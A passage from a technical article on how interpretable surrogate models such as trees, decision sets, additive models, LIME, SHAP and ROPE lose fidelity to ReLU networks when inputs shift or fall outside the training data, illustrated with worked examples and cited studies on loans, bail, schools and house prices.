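Layer normalisation, a standard part of most language models, can also stop the growth by rescaling a layer's activations to a fixed mean and spread. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, prove that one normalisation layer anywhere in an infinitely wide network keeps its expected output bounded, however far the input is from the training data. In their small experiments, ordinary ReLU networks continued the trend at the edge of the data, while networks with layer normalisation soon levelled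 off. Ziomek and colleagues also show that a network with layer normalisation can have other weights that fit the training data equally well but produce arbitrarily large outputs elsewhere, so the guarantee depends on how training proceeds.

According to *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023), the predictions of networks with many inputs often drift towards a constant as inputs become less like the training data. This constant is often close to the best prediction the network could make without seeing the input. A tree instead keeps returning the value of whichever leaf the input falls into. If a network's scores average 1 and the tree's outermost leaf returns 5, the gap between their predictions approaches 4 as the network reverts to its average.

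Rocha and colleagues limit the claim of unbounded growth to networks that predict an unrestricted number and have no normalisation. A small ReLU network that scores loan applications from a dozen features qualifies if it has no normalisation layers and the score is its raw output, but most image classifiers and language models do not. An analyst should therefore check the network's activations and normalisation layers, if possible, before assuming that its output is bounded or unbounded far from the training data.

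### Prices outside an experiment

An example from economics shows how a flat tail can lead to a bad decision. *Deep Learning for Individual Heterogeneity* (Farrell, Liang and Misra, 2026) uses data from a South African lender that sent people loan offers at randomly assigned interest rates. The data cover 40,507 people and 46 rates, and record whether each person applied. The task is to estimate how demand depends on the rate and then find the rate that brings in the most revenue.

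They fitted random forests, neural networks and a logit choice model, an S-shaped curve that economists commonly use for yes-or-no decisions. Both networks and a smoothed version of the forest gave demand curves that looked reasonable over the observed rates. Then they extended the curves to rates as high as 200%. The forest's predicted demand was flat beyond the data, so its predicted revenue rose in proportion to the rate, and the revenue-maximizing rate was infinite. Fresh data would not reveal the problem, because every forest goes flat beyond its data and would give the same infinite rate.

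One of the networks closely matched the logit model over the observed rates, but the two predicted very different demand and revenue outside them. Neither was fitted to imitate the other, but an analyst who used the logit model as a surrogate for that network would probably have measured high fidelity at the observed rates and then drawn the wrong conclusions about the network's predictions at other rates.

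### Inputs that no rule covers

A decision set is also made of thresholds, so its output eventually becomes constant along any ray. It assigns a default label to inputs that satisfy no rule, and a shift can make such inputs much more common.

Suppose a decision set's rules cover 98% of past loan applicants, and the network approves 65% of the other 2%. The default label is then "approve", which lowers fidelity by only 0.7 percentage points. If 30% of applicants in a new market satisfy no rule, and the network rejects nearly all of them, the default disagrees with the network on almost 30% of all applicants. Even when the default matches the network's decision, it explains nothing about the network.

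Coverage can be low even without a shift. *Learning High Coverage Discriminative Parsimonious Rulesets* (Antony, Sankaran et al., 2026) tested rule-learning algorithms on twelve datasets. On average, rules from IDS covered only 35% of test inputs and rules from RIPPER covered 31%, leaving the rest to the default. These rules were fitted to true labels, so the figures don't measure the coverage of surrogates, but an analyst can run the same algorithms on a network's outputs. The paper's own algorithms, which choose rules to maximise coverage, averaged more than 2.5 times the coverage of IDS.

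A rule can have high coverage on the data and still be unreliable beyond it. Lakkaraju and Caruana included coverage in the objective for their decision sets, but counted only inputs in the dataset. Their rules use conditions such as "age is at least 50", which have no upper limit. One of the example rules from Antony and colleagues predicts heart disease for patients over 41 who have no chest pain symptoms and a maximum heart rate of at most 159. It applies to a 100-year-old and to someone whose heart rate never exceeds 60, whether or not the data contain anyone like them. In the one-dimensional example, the rule "if $x > 0$, approve" matches the network on all positive inputs up to 4 but fails on every input above 6.

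Some methods leave out the default rule, so they don't present its prediction as a description of the network. *An Interpretable Rule Creation Method for Black-Box Models based on Surrogate Trees* (2024) extracts rules from a surrogate tree and gives no explanation for inputs that none of them covers. Requiring more precise rules leaves fewer of them and lowers coverage. In *Hybrid Predictive Model* (2019), the black-box model decides the inputs that the rules don't cover.

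Neither protects against open-ended rules, however. An applicant who earns ten times the highest income in the data still satisfies "if income exceeds 60,000, approve", so the method treats her as covered. The analyst could cap the condition at the highest income in the data, such as 210,000, so that the rule doesn't apply to her. But this makes every rule longer, and unfamiliar combinations of features can still fall within the limits.

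### Trees with linear leaves

If constant leaves cause the gap, an obvious remedy is to put a linear model in each leaf. *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation* (Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues, 2023) compares four algorithms for growing surrogate trees with a simple additive model in each leaf. LightGBM, a widely used program for boosted trees, also offers linear leaves.

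In the one-dimensional example, a tree with two linear leaves and a split at $x = 3$ can match the network exactly on $[0, 4]$. It also matches at every input above 4, including $x = 10$, because its right-hand leaf has the same slope as the network's final piece. It fails below zero, where the network is flat but the left-hand leaf continues with a slope of 1. At $x = -5$ this leaf returns −5, while the tree with constant leaves is off by only 0.25. The linear tree misses the network's bend at zero because the bend is at the edge of the data and no fitting input lies below it.

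Rocha and colleagues state a related condition for networks that learn a piecewise linear function. The training data must contain every bend of the function, or the network will continue the wrong piece. A network trained on three teeth of a fifty-tooth sawtooth does not reproduce the other forty-seven. The same condition applies to a linear-leaf surrogate that imitates a ReLU network, so the surrogate's training data must contain every bend of the network's function.

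When a bend lies outside the data, linear leaves can do worse than constant ones. Suppose the fitting data in the example stop at $x = 3$. At $x = 10$, the network returns −4, but the linear leaf continues upwards and returns 10, a gap of 14. A tree with constant leaves of width 0.5 returns 2.75, a gap of 6.75. Measurements by Xu and colleagues suggest that large bends beyond the data are uncommon in small ReLU networks, which favours linear leaves. But those networks learned simple functions from evenly spread data, whereas real data are sparse at the edges.

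The splits must also fall in the right places. With data on $[0, 4]$ again, if the last leaf covers 2 to 4, the network's peak is in the middle of it. The best-fitting line is then flat, and the leaf extrapolates exactly as a constant leaf would. If the split falls at 2.9 instead of 3, the slope is −0.95 instead of −1, and the gap between the leaf and the network grows from 0.3 at $x = 10$ to 4.5 at $x = 100$.

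In a tree fitted to real data, the outermost slope may depend on very few inputs. Loh, Chen and Zheng (2007), in *Extrapolation Errors in Linear Model Trees*, fitted a tree with a line or simple curve in each leaf to professors' salaries at 694 American colleges. In one leaf, a single college largely determined the slope, and in two others, a pair of colleges determined how the curve bent at the end. They also point out that a leaf can extrapolate within the overall range of the data. Each leaf is fitted only to its own inputs, so a new input may land in a part of the leaf that had no inputs, even if other leaves had inputs with similar values.

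Their remedy is to limit the leaves' predictions to the range of outputs seen in training, or to hold them constant once an input leaves the range of the leaf's own data. On 52 datasets, this usually reduced prediction error and rarely increased it. It can make a surrogate less accurate, however, because the output of a ReLU network may have no natural limits, unlike a salary. Limiting the two-leaf tree to outputs between 0 and 3, the range seen on $[0, 4]$, corrects its error on the left, where the network is flat. But on the right, the tree now returns 0 at $x = 10$ instead of the correct −4, and the error grows as $x$ increases further.

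Linear leaves have brought only modest gains in predicting real outcomes. Numata and Tanaka predicted how well 1,290 compounds dissolve in water, and scored the unusual compounds separately. On these, their forest with linear leaves had an average error of 0.63, compared with 0.66 for an ordinary random forest and 0.63 for another kind of forest with constant leaves, and the differences were not significant. The forest with linear leaves did much better on the least soluble compound, because solubility fell steadily with the number of chlorine atoms and the linear leaves continued the trend. Linear leaves might help more when they imitate a ReLU network, because the network becomes linear far from its data, while solubility may not.

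With more than one feature, a tree has many more slopes to match. A network with two features and a single hidden layer of 64 units can have 128 regions that stretch to infinity, each with its own slope, because 64 lines in general position divide the plane into 128 unbounded regions. A readable tree with ten linear leaves has at most ten slopes. It may follow the network closely in directions where the fitting data are plentiful, but in most other directions it extrapolates with the slope of a different region.

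## How additive and linear surrogates fail when features combine in new ways

An additive surrogate has one curve per feature, so a rise in income from 40,000 to 50,000 changes its output by the same amount for every applicant. In a network, that amount can depend on another feature, such as the applicant's savings, which is called an interaction. If the two features move together in the fitting data, separate curves can reproduce their joint effect almost perfectly, but the surrogate then fails to match the network on applicants with other combinations of the features.

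### Fitting the curves

An analyst can add pairwise terms $h_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$ to the additive form $g(x) = h_0 + \sum_i h_i(x_i)$, but twelve features make 66 pairs, so most surrogates include only a few pairwise terms or none. Tan and colleagues fitted their curves by least squares, using two methods. One used splines, which are weighted sums of fixed smooth functions, with a penalty for bumpiness. The other added up many small trees, each restricted to a single feature.

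Without pairwise terms, the best-fitting curves satisfy

$$h_i(x_i) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\Big[f(x) - h_0 - \sum_{j \neq i} h_j(x_j) \,\Big|\, x_i\Big]$$

The income curve's value at 60,000 is the average of what the other curves leave unexplained among applicants in $P$ who earn 60,000. If nearly all of these applicants also have large savings, the average includes the network's response to that combination of income and savings.

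### An interaction hidden in two curves

A loan network might score applicants by the weaker of two ratings, $x_1$ for income and $x_2$ for savings, so that $f(x) = \min(x_1, x_2)$. Three ReLUs compute this exactly:

$$\min(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$$

The surrogate $g(x) = (x_1 + x_2)/2$ has no interaction term and differs from the network by $|x_1 - x_2|/2$. If the difference between the two ratings is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, the average gap is about 0.04. If the average of the ratings is also spread evenly from −3 to 3, R squared is 0.999. Subtracting 0.04 from every surrogate output would improve the fit slightly, but apart from small effects at the edges, no additive model would fit better than this shifted version.

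An applicant with an excellent income and no savings, at $(3, -3)$, gets −3 from the network and 0 from the surrogate. Each rating is within the range of the data, but the combination is new. If the two ratings become independent and each is spread evenly from −3 to 3, the average gap between the network and the surrogate rises to 1 and R squared falls to 0.25.

Better curves cannot remove the problem. Any surrogate made only of single-feature curves satisfies

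$$g(3,3) + g(-3,-3) = g(3,-3) + g(-3,3)$$

because both sides add up the same curve values. For the network, the left side is 0 and the right side is −6. The surrogate's errors at the four corners must therefore total at least 6, and at least one of them must be 1.5 or more. The analyst can also use this equation as a test: if four queries to the network break it, the network has an interaction.

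The slopes in the fitting data also contain a warning sign. When $x_1$ is the lower rating, the network's output rises one for one with it; otherwise, the output doesn't respond to $x_1$. The surrogate's slope is always one half. *SAILS* (2026) fits additive models to local effects, which describe how a model's output changes as one feature crosses a short interval. Comparing such changes could expose this interaction without any inputs from outside $P$.

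A pairwise term could represent the minimum exactly, but the data determine its values only in a narrow band around $x_1 = x_2$. Elsewhere, its values depend on the fitting method. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a model of Californian house prices in which the term for latitude and longitude initially put the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean.

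Curves can absorb part of an interaction even when the features are independent. Tan and colleagues trained networks on made-up functions of ten independent features between −1 and 1. The root-mean-square gap between surrogate and network was 0.07 or 0.08 when the function was purely additive, and 0.35 when they added three interaction terms. One of these terms, $|x_3|^{2|x_4|}$, averages $1/(2|x_4|+1)$ over $x_3$, so the curve for $x_4$ gained a peak at zero. Another, $x_1 x_2$, averages zero over either feature, and the curve for $x_2$ did not change.

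In an experiment with correlated features, Tan, Hooker and colleagues (2018, *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models*) doubled the recorded number of bicycle hires at temperatures between 15 and 18 degrees and retrained the network. The surrogate's curve for temperature correctly gained a bump, but so did its curve for how warm the air feels, which has a correlation of 0.988 with temperature. The second bump is not necessarily an error by the surrogate, because the retrained network may itself have split the effect between the two features. Whether it did would matter on days when the two temperatures differ sharply.

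### How the data change the curves

The functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) splits a function into a constant, a main effect for each feature, and interactions among two or more features. For independent features, the main effect of $x_i$ is the function's average at that value minus its overall average:

$$f_i(x_i) = \mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid x_i] - \mathbb{E}[f(x)]$$

The interaction between two features is what remains of the average given both, after subtracting the constant and the two main effects.

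For dependent features, Giles Hooker proposed a generalised version in 2007. As Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, restate it, the components $f_S$, one for each set $S$ of features, minimise

$$\int \Big(\sum_S f_S(x_S) - f(x)\Big)^2 p(x)\,dx$$

subject to a constraint. Under $P$, each component must be orthogonal to every function of only some of its own features, meaning that their product averages zero. An interaction between income and savings thus contains nothing that a curve for either one could explain. Because the constraint depends on $p$, a different input distribution gives a different split of the same function.

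The product of two features shows how much the split can change. Take a network that returns $x_1 x_2$ (a ReLU network can only approximate this), with both features normal with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and correlation $\rho$. The best additive surrogate is

$$g(x) = \rho + \frac{\rho}{1+\rho^2}\big[(x_1^2 - 1) + (x_2^2 - 1)\big]$$

| Correlation | Shape of each curve | R squared of the best additive surrogate | R squared of the surrogate fitted at 0.9 |
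|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | U | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | shallower U | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| 0 | flat | 0 | −1.80 |
| −0.9 | upside-down U | 0.99 | −4.76 |

The network and the distribution of each individual feature are the same in every row. An analyst with data from the first row would report that extreme values of either feature raise the score, while an analyst with data from the last row would report that they lower it. Both surrogates would have an R squared of 0.99.

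Lengerich and colleagues found a similar dependence in a surrogate for COMPAS, a score that American courts use in bail decisions. They fitted an additive model with pairwise terms to the scores, then calculated its main effects under several assumed distributions of defendants. The surrogate's predictions stayed the same, but the strength of its main effects varied considerably. They conclude that main effects are meaningful only for a stated distribution.

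The split may not be unique. Ferrere and colleagues guarantee a unique split if the density is above some positive minimum everywhere in a box, which requires every combination of values in the box to be possible. The narrow band of income and savings ratings falls far short of this condition. *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs* (Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues, 2023) uses weaker conditions, but they still rule out perfect dependence, such as one feature always equalling another.

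With three or more dependent features, an additive surrogate's curves can also differ from the main effects. For example, if an interaction between savings and debt correlates with age, a least-squares fit will put part of it into the curve for age, even if the network ignores age.

Ferrere and colleagues found in experiments that main effects and pairwise interactions often captured most of the variance in a model's output. But this variance depends on $P$ and gives almost no weight to rare combinations, so capturing most of it does not mean the remaining terms can be safely left out. In the example of the two ratings, main effects alone capture more than 99.9% of the variance.

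### Past the last data point

Outside the range of the data, how each curve continues depends on its type. Curves made of trees stay flat, like the trees in the previous section. A natural cubic spline continues in a straight line. An ordinary cubic spline may continue as a cubic, depending on the software, and a term too small to notice near the data can then dominate. For example, $0.01(x-3)^3$ adds 0.08 at $x = 5$ and 3.43 at $x = 10$. *Neural Additive Models*, by Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues, uses a small network for each curve, and if the network uses ReLUs, the curve eventually becomes a straight line.

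The example of the two ratings shows what these rules can and cannot fix. Both surrogates below follow $(x_1 + x_2)/2$ while the ratings are between −3 and 3:

| Input | Network | Surrogate with flat ends | Surrogate with straight ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(5, 5)$ | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| $(5, -5)$ | −5 | 0 | 0 |

Straight ends give the right answer when both ratings rise together, as they did in the fitting data, but both surrogates are off by 5 when the ratings move apart.

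A surrogate can have exactly the right slope in each feature and still fail on a new combination of features. For example, a network might model two drugs whose joint effect has a ceiling by returning $\min(x_1 + x_2, 3)$ for doses $x_1$ and $x_2$. If the fitting data contain only one drug at a time, in doses from 0 to 3, the surrogate $g(x) = x_1 + x_2$ matches the network on every input in the data. But at $(3, 3)$, the network returns 3 and the surrogate returns 6.

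*Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (Šola, Shen and Bühlmann, 2026) studies data in which only one feature, such as a drug, is active at a time. Predicting combinations from such data is straightforward if the function is additive, but interactions require further assumptions. The paper's method assumes that random noise enters inside the interaction, so the spread of responses to single drugs carries information about combinations. A network that always returns the same output for the same input has no such spread, but the surrogate's maker can get the information more directly by running the network on the combinations.

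### Linear surrogates

A linear surrogate is an additive surrogate whose curves are all straight lines, so it has all the problems above. Like a linear leaf in a tree, it misses any bend outside the data, and it also misses bends inside the data. For example, when fitted to a network that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ on data spread evenly from −3 to 3, it has a slope of one half everywhere, while the network's slope is 0 for negative $x$ and 1 for positive $x$.

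On bicycle data drawn from $P$, each restriction on the surrogate increased its error. Tan and colleagues compared predictions with actual hires and measured a root-mean-square error, in units of the scaled hire count, of 0.38 for the network, 0.60 for a surrogate with pairwise terms, 0.98 for one with curves only, and 1.39 for a linear one that used few features. By the triangle inequality, the linear surrogate's outputs must differ from the network's by at least 1.01 in root mean square, and the curves-only surrogate's by at least 0.60. On datasets about pneumonia and credit, however, pairwise terms made almost no difference to accuracy.

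Correlated features can also cause a linear surrogate that uses few features to fail, even if the network has no interactions between features. For a network that computes $x_1 + x_2$, the surrogate $g(x) = 2x_1$ differs from the network by an average of only 0.08 on the narrow band of ratings, but by 6 at $(3, -3)$.

LIME, a popular method for explaining individual predictions, fits a linear model to the network's outputs near one input. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so this model can match the network exactly near that input. For instance, the network that takes the lower rating returns $x_1$ around $(1, 2)$. If the applicant loses her savings and her ratings change to $(1, -2)$, the local model still returns 1, while the network returns −2.

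### When an additive surrogate carries over

An additive surrogate does carry over to new combinations if the network has no interactions and the surrogate's curves are accurate over each feature's whole range. If $f(x) = c + \sum_i f_i(x_i)$, then

$$|f(x) - g(x)| \leq |c - h_0| + \sum_i |f_i(x_i) - h_i(x_i)|$$

If the constant is right and each of the twelve curves is within 0.01 of the network's, the gap is at most 0.12 for any combination of values within those ranges. But high fidelity on $P$ doesn't guarantee accurate curves, as $2x_1$ shows. The features must vary separately enough for the fit to distinguish their effects. *Engression* (2023) cites Dong and Ma's work on additive functions, which studies average performance under a new distribution and assumes that each feature's marginal distribution doesn't change much.

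For an additive surrogate to be faithful, the network itself must have no interactions between features, but it may have some even if the process that produced its training data has none. On a purely additive test function, Tan and colleagues found that an additive model trained directly on the data had an error of 0.02, while their larger network had an error of 0.14. They attribute the difference to the network's layers, which mix all the features, creating combinations that the original function lacks.

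Whether an additive surrogate fails also depends on the scale of the output. A product of two positive features contains an interaction, but Lengerich and colleagues point out that its logarithm is a sum, $\log x_1 + \log x_2$. If a network multiplies two such features, an additive surrogate fitted to the logarithm of its output can match it on new combinations, while one fitted to the output itself cannot.

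## Measured fidelity losses on tabular data and fitting against anticipated shifts

Constructed examples, such as the one with income and savings ratings, show that a surrogate can lose most of its fidelity after a shift, but not how much surrogates lose on real records. Lakkaraju and colleagues provide the most direct measurements of that loss and propose a way to fit surrogates that lose less.

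### Surrogates moved from one place to another

The researchers used three sets of records, each from two places. The bail records cover 31,000 defendants in two American states, and the task is to predict who will commit a new crime while on bail. The school records cover 19,000 students in two districts, and the task is to predict who will graduate on time. The health records cover 22,000 patients in two Californian counties, and the task is to predict who has diabetes. For each task, the researchers used the records from one place to fit surrogates to a five-layer network, then measured the surrogates' fidelity in both places.

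The surrogates came from LIME, SHAP and MUSE, three existing methods. LIME fits a local linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of an input. SHAP also fits a linear model around one input, but its weights are Shapley values, which come from a game theory rule for dividing a total among contributors. MUSE produces a two-level decision set for the whole network. Its outer rules select subgroups, such as defendants under 30, and its inner rules predict the label within each.

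LIME and SHAP explain only one prediction at a time, so the researchers kept the local models for a few representative people and used the nearest representative's model for everyone else. The results therefore don't apply to fitting a separate LIME model for each new defendant.

| Fidelity to the network | Bail | School | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| **LIME** | 0.79 → 0.64 | 0.68 → 0.57 | 0.81 → 0.69 |
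| **SHAP** | 0.76 → 0.66 | 0.67 → 0.59 | 0.83 → 0.68 |
| **MUSE** | 0.75 → 0.59 | 0.66 → 0.51 | 0.79 → 0.61 |

Every surrogate lost between 8 and 18 percentage points of fidelity. MUSE lost the most on all three tasks. As Lakkaraju and colleagues suggest, this is probably because it learns only from the original records, while LIME and SHAP also query the network on altered ones. In the second school district, MUSE agreed with the network on 51% of students. There are only two labels, so a surrogate that gave every student the network's more common label would have agreed on at least 50%.

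These losses don't require a drastic shift. On the bail data, MUSE's disagreement with the network rose from 25% to 41%. By the density-ratio bound, a shift could have caused this rise without making any kind of defendant more than 1.64 times as common. The results do not show whether the cause was a different mix of defendants, new combinations of features or extrapolation.

The researchers measured starting fidelity on the same records they used to fit the surrogates, so ordinary overfitting may account for part of each fall. It probably doesn't account for most of the fall, since small surrogates fitted to thousands of records usually overfit by only a few points. A bigger weakness is that the tests cover only three pairs of places, each in one direction, and other pairs of states might be more or less alike.

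The surrogates also started with low fidelity to the network, but a closer initial fit did not always reduce the loss. The researchers repeated the test with other models in place of the network, including a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier that the surrogates could imitate more closely. On the health data, LIME's fidelity to it fell from 0.93 in the first county to 0.75 in the second, a loss of 18 points, compared with 12 for the network.

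### Changing one property at a time

To study different kinds of shift separately, Lakkaraju and colleagues also generated data from normal distributions with 2 to 10 features. They trained a network on 5,000 points, fitted the surrogates, then drew new points after changing the features' correlations, means or variances. They averaged the results over 100 runs.

When the correlations changed, MUSE lost the most fidelity, and LIME and SHAP lost nearly as much. When the means changed, MUSE lost fidelity even when the shift was small, while LIME and SHAP lost much less. Changes in variance had similar effects. Querying the network on altered inputs, as LIME and SHAP do, seems to have helped less against new correlations than against new means.

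The sizes of these losses are of little use for estimating losses on real data, because the researchers assigned the labels at random and the networks had no real pattern to learn. Their method for setting correlations also can't work exactly as described. It draws a single value between −1 and 1 as the correlation for every pair of features, but ten features cannot all have correlations below −1/9 with one another.

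### Fitting against the worst shift

Their remedy, ROPE (RObust Post hoc Explanations), fits the surrogate to shifted versions of the data as well as to the data itself. A shift $\delta$ is a list of changes, one per feature, such as "raise income by 10,000 and leave everything else alone". The analyst chooses a set $\Delta$ of shifts to guard against, and looks for the surrogate whose loss is smallest under the worst of them:

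$$g = \arg\min_{h \in \mathcal{G}} \; \max_{\delta \in \Delta} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\big[\ell(h(x+\delta), f(x+\delta))\big]$$

This is called a minimax objective. It compares the surrogate with the network's output on the shifted input, $f(x+\delta)$, so ROPE has to query the network on inputs that may not occur in the data.

Finding the worst shift for a whole population can be intractable. ROPE instead minimises an upper bound, which moves the maximum inside the expectation:

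$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\big[\ell(g(x+\delta), f(x+\delta))\big] \;\leq\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \ell(g(x+\delta), f(x+\delta))\Big]$$

Everyone undergoes the same shift on the left side, while on the right side each person undergoes whichever shift is worst for them. Suppose there are two applicants, and the surrogate disagrees with the network on one only if incomes rise and on the other only if debts rise. If $\Delta$ contains just those two shifts, the left side is 50% because each shift causes disagreement on one applicant, and the right side is 100% because each applicant gets the shift that causes disagreement.

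The bound is pessimistic, but it also protects against more kinds of shift. Moving everyone by the same amount changes the means of the features but not their correlations or variances. The right side covers any population that can arise by moving each person separately within $\Delta$, which can change correlations and variances too. This may be why ROPE also did well in the synthetic tests of those changes, losing less than 10% of its fidelity when correlations changed.

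For $\Delta$, Lakkaraju and colleagues want shifts that change at most $s_0$ features, each by at most $\delta_{\max}$. They reason that people who read an explanation usually want to know what would happen if a few things about a person were different. That set is awkward to optimise over because it isn't convex: halfway between a shift in income and a shift in debt is a shift in both. They therefore use a slightly different set:

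$$\Delta = \Big\{\delta : \sum_i |\delta_i| \leq s_0 \;\text{ and }\; |\delta_i| \leq \delta_{\max} \text{ for every } i\Big\}$$

With $s_0 = 2$ and $\delta_{\max} = 1$, this still allows two features to change by 1 each, but it also allows four features to change by 0.5 each.

When the outputs are numbers, the loss is the absolute gap, and the average worst-case gap is at most $\epsilon$, changing any single feature by up to $\delta_{\max}$ changes the surrogate's and the network's outputs by amounts that differ by at most $2\epsilon$ on average. The surrogate that relied on $x_1$ when the network used $x_2$ would fail this test, because raising $x_1$ alone can change the surrogate's output while the network's stays the same.

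How ROPE searches for the worst shift depends on the surrogate. For a linear model it uses adversarial training, which repeats these steps:

1. Take an input $x$ from the data and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to $x$, which shows how fast the loss grows as each feature changes.
2. Find the shift in $\Delta$ that increases the loss most according to this gradient. With $s_0 = 2$ and $\delta_{\max} = 1$, it moves the two features with the steepest gradients by 1 each.
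3. Adjust the surrogate's weights to reduce the loss at the shifted input.

The gradient in step 1 depends on how both the network's output and the surrogate's output change. An analyst who can only query the network would have to estimate the network's contribution from extra queries.

Decision sets have no weights to adjust gradually, so ROPE samples shifts from $\Delta$ at random. It then penalises a rule for each person it covers whom the network would label differently from the rule after at least one of those shifts. For example, the rule "if income exceeds 60,000, approve" covers an applicant who earns 61,000. If one sampled shift lowers her income to 55,000 and the network then refuses her, ROPE penalises the rule, even though it would no longer apply to her. ROPE checks a rule's condition only on the original input to keep the optimisation tractable. The penalty favours rules that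 stay far from the network's decision boundary.

Neither search is exhaustive. The gradient gives only local information about the worst shift, and a random sample can miss it, so a surrogate may still fail on some shifts inside $\Delta$.

### What robustness gained and cost

Lakkaraju and colleagues tested ROPE with a single surrogate for the whole population, and with several surrogates, one for each cluster of similar people:

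| Fidelity to the network | Bail | School | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One logistic model** | 0.61 → 0.59 | 0.57 → 0.57 | 0.70 → 0.68 |
| **One decision set** | 0.64 → 0.61 | 0.65 → 0.63 | 0.73 → 0.69 |
| **Several logistic models** | 0.79 → 0.74 | 0.70 → 0.69 | 0.82 → 0.76 |
| **Several decision sets** | 0.82 → 0.77 | 0.73 → 0.71 | 0.84 → 0.78 |

The falls in fidelity range from zero to about 7% of the starting value, compared with 12% to 23% for LIME, SHAP and MUSE. But a small fall does not guarantee high fidelity after the shift. The single logistic model had the smallest falls, yet its fidelity was only 0.61 on the bail data it was fitted to. In the second state it scored 0.59, below LIME at 0.64 and SHAP at 0.66, and it did not beat either of them after the shift on any of the three tasks.

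ROPE fares better when its single robust decision set is compared with MUSE. On the bail data, the robust set's fidelity was 11 points lower than MUSE's in the first state and 2 points higher in the second. On the school data it was 1 point lower in the first location and 12 higher in the second, and on the health data it was 6 lower and 8 higher. An analyst who expects to use the surrogate only in the first location would prefer MUSE, at least on the bail and health data.

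The versions with several surrogates did well in both states. In the second state, the version with several decision sets agreed with the network on 77% of defendants, 11 percentage points more than the best existing method. These versions use as many local models as LIME and SHAP, but someone has to read all of them and know which one applies.

These comparisons don't show how much of the gain comes from the minimax objective, because the study includes no ordinary logistic model fitted to the whole population and no ordinary models fitted to the same clusters. The single logistic model's score of 0.61 may be low because of robust fitting, or because one linear model can't approximate the network well.

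In a further test, the researchers replaced the network with a logistic regression trained on one state's bail records, so the true coefficients were known, and fitted surrogates to it on the other state's records. The distance between the surrogate's coefficients and the true ones was 2.69 for the single ROPE model, 4.37 for LIME and 4.28 for SHAP. ROPE came closest but did not recover the logistic regression, even though it had exactly the right form to do so.

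### Shifts outside the chosen set

ROPE protects only against the shifts in $\Delta$, which the analyst has to choose before she knows what the new population looks like. In the income and savings example, the two ratings differ by about 0.1 in the data. If $\Delta$ lets each rating move by up to 1, fitting covers applicants whose ratings differ by up to about 2. The applicant at $(3, -3)$, whose ratings differ by 6, is still far outside that range, so the objective doesn't constrain the surrogate there.

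A larger $\Delta$ covers more applicants, but it also includes more who could not exist, such as a 22-year-old with 30 years of work experience. A small surrogate then has to use some of its few rules or coefficients to match the network's predictions for them. Its fidelity may also be as low as the single logistic model's, because no readable model can match the network over so wide a region. An analyst who knows something about the new population may do better to query the network on inputs that resemble it than to perturb the old inputs in every direction.

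### House prices at both ends of the income range

Eshbaugh tested a linear surrogate on data outside the range it was fitted on. He trained a network with one hidden layer of 128 ReLUs to predict Californian house prices, using only the middle 80% of the income range, and fitted the surrogate to the network's outputs there. He then tested both models on the bottom and top tenths. He measured fidelity as R squared between the surrogate and the network, and the models' errors as root-mean-square errors against actual prices.

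| Income range | Fidelity | Network's error | Surrogate's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bottom 10%** | 0.289 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| **Middle 80%** | about 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| **Top 10%** | about 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

The surrogate was a mediocre imitation of the original network to begin with. Its fidelity fell by more than half at the bottom of the range but hardly changed at the top, so a test at one end would have been misleading about the other.

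Eshbaugh attributes the fall to strongly nonlinear behaviour by the network at low incomes. That may be right, but the network's outputs may also vary less there. If their variance halved and the mean squared gap stayed the same, R squared would fall from 0.65 to 0.30. R squared could also stay steady at the top of the income range despite a larger gap, if the outputs vary more there.

Someone who checked the surrogate only against actual prices would have wrongly concluded that it had become a better stand-in for the network in both the top and bottom tenths. In the top tenth, the network's error rose sharply, and the surrogate went from predicting prices much worse than the network to predicting them better, but its fidelity stayed the same. In the bottom tenth, the difference between the two models' errors shrank from 0.199 to 0.128, while fidelity fell sharply.

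### Differences within one population

Neither study tested an additive surrogate or a single decision tree. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) fitted additive models and small trees to networks on four datasets, but compared their fidelity on held-out records between groups within one population.

On data about whether law students pass the bar exam, the additive surrogate's fidelity was 13.5 points below its overall average for the worst-served racial group, and the tree's was 11.5 points below. If such a group came to make up the whole population and agreement within it stayed the same, the surrogate's overall fidelity would fall by that amount. On the other three datasets, which cover income, deaths in intensive care and reoffending, the largest shortfall was 1.2 points.

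The size of the gap depended on the source model and its training data. When Balagopalan and colleagues replaced the law-school network with a logistic regression, the additive surrogate's shortfall dropped from 13.5 points to 0.9, as expected, since an additive model can reproduce a logistic regression exactly. About 95% of the students pass, but the network was trained on data rebalanced to contain equal numbers of passes and failures. Without this rebalancing, the average difference in fidelity between racial groups fell from about 7 points to 3 or 4.

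An analyst can't assume that the smallest group is the most vulnerable to fidelity loss. On the income data, the additive surrogate was least faithful for the larger sex group. Repeating records from smaller groups until all groups were equally large did not reliably improve fidelity. Repetition gives those records more weight in the fit but adds no new information about the network.

Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, come closer to testing a shift. They removed part of one group's range from the training data and measured LIME's fidelity on the full range. In simulations, the gap in fidelity between groups grew as the training and test data overlapped less, rising from 0.2 points to as much as 4.5 for a network. On real income data, as overlap fell from 100% to 20%, the gap grew from 2.9 to 4.6 points for one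 network but shrank from 2.9 to 0.5 for another. The two networks differed in whether they used gender as an input. The researchers trained a new network at each level of overlap and refitted LIME around every test person, so the results don't show how a fixed surrogate fares when its inputs change.

### Trees fitted to both distributions

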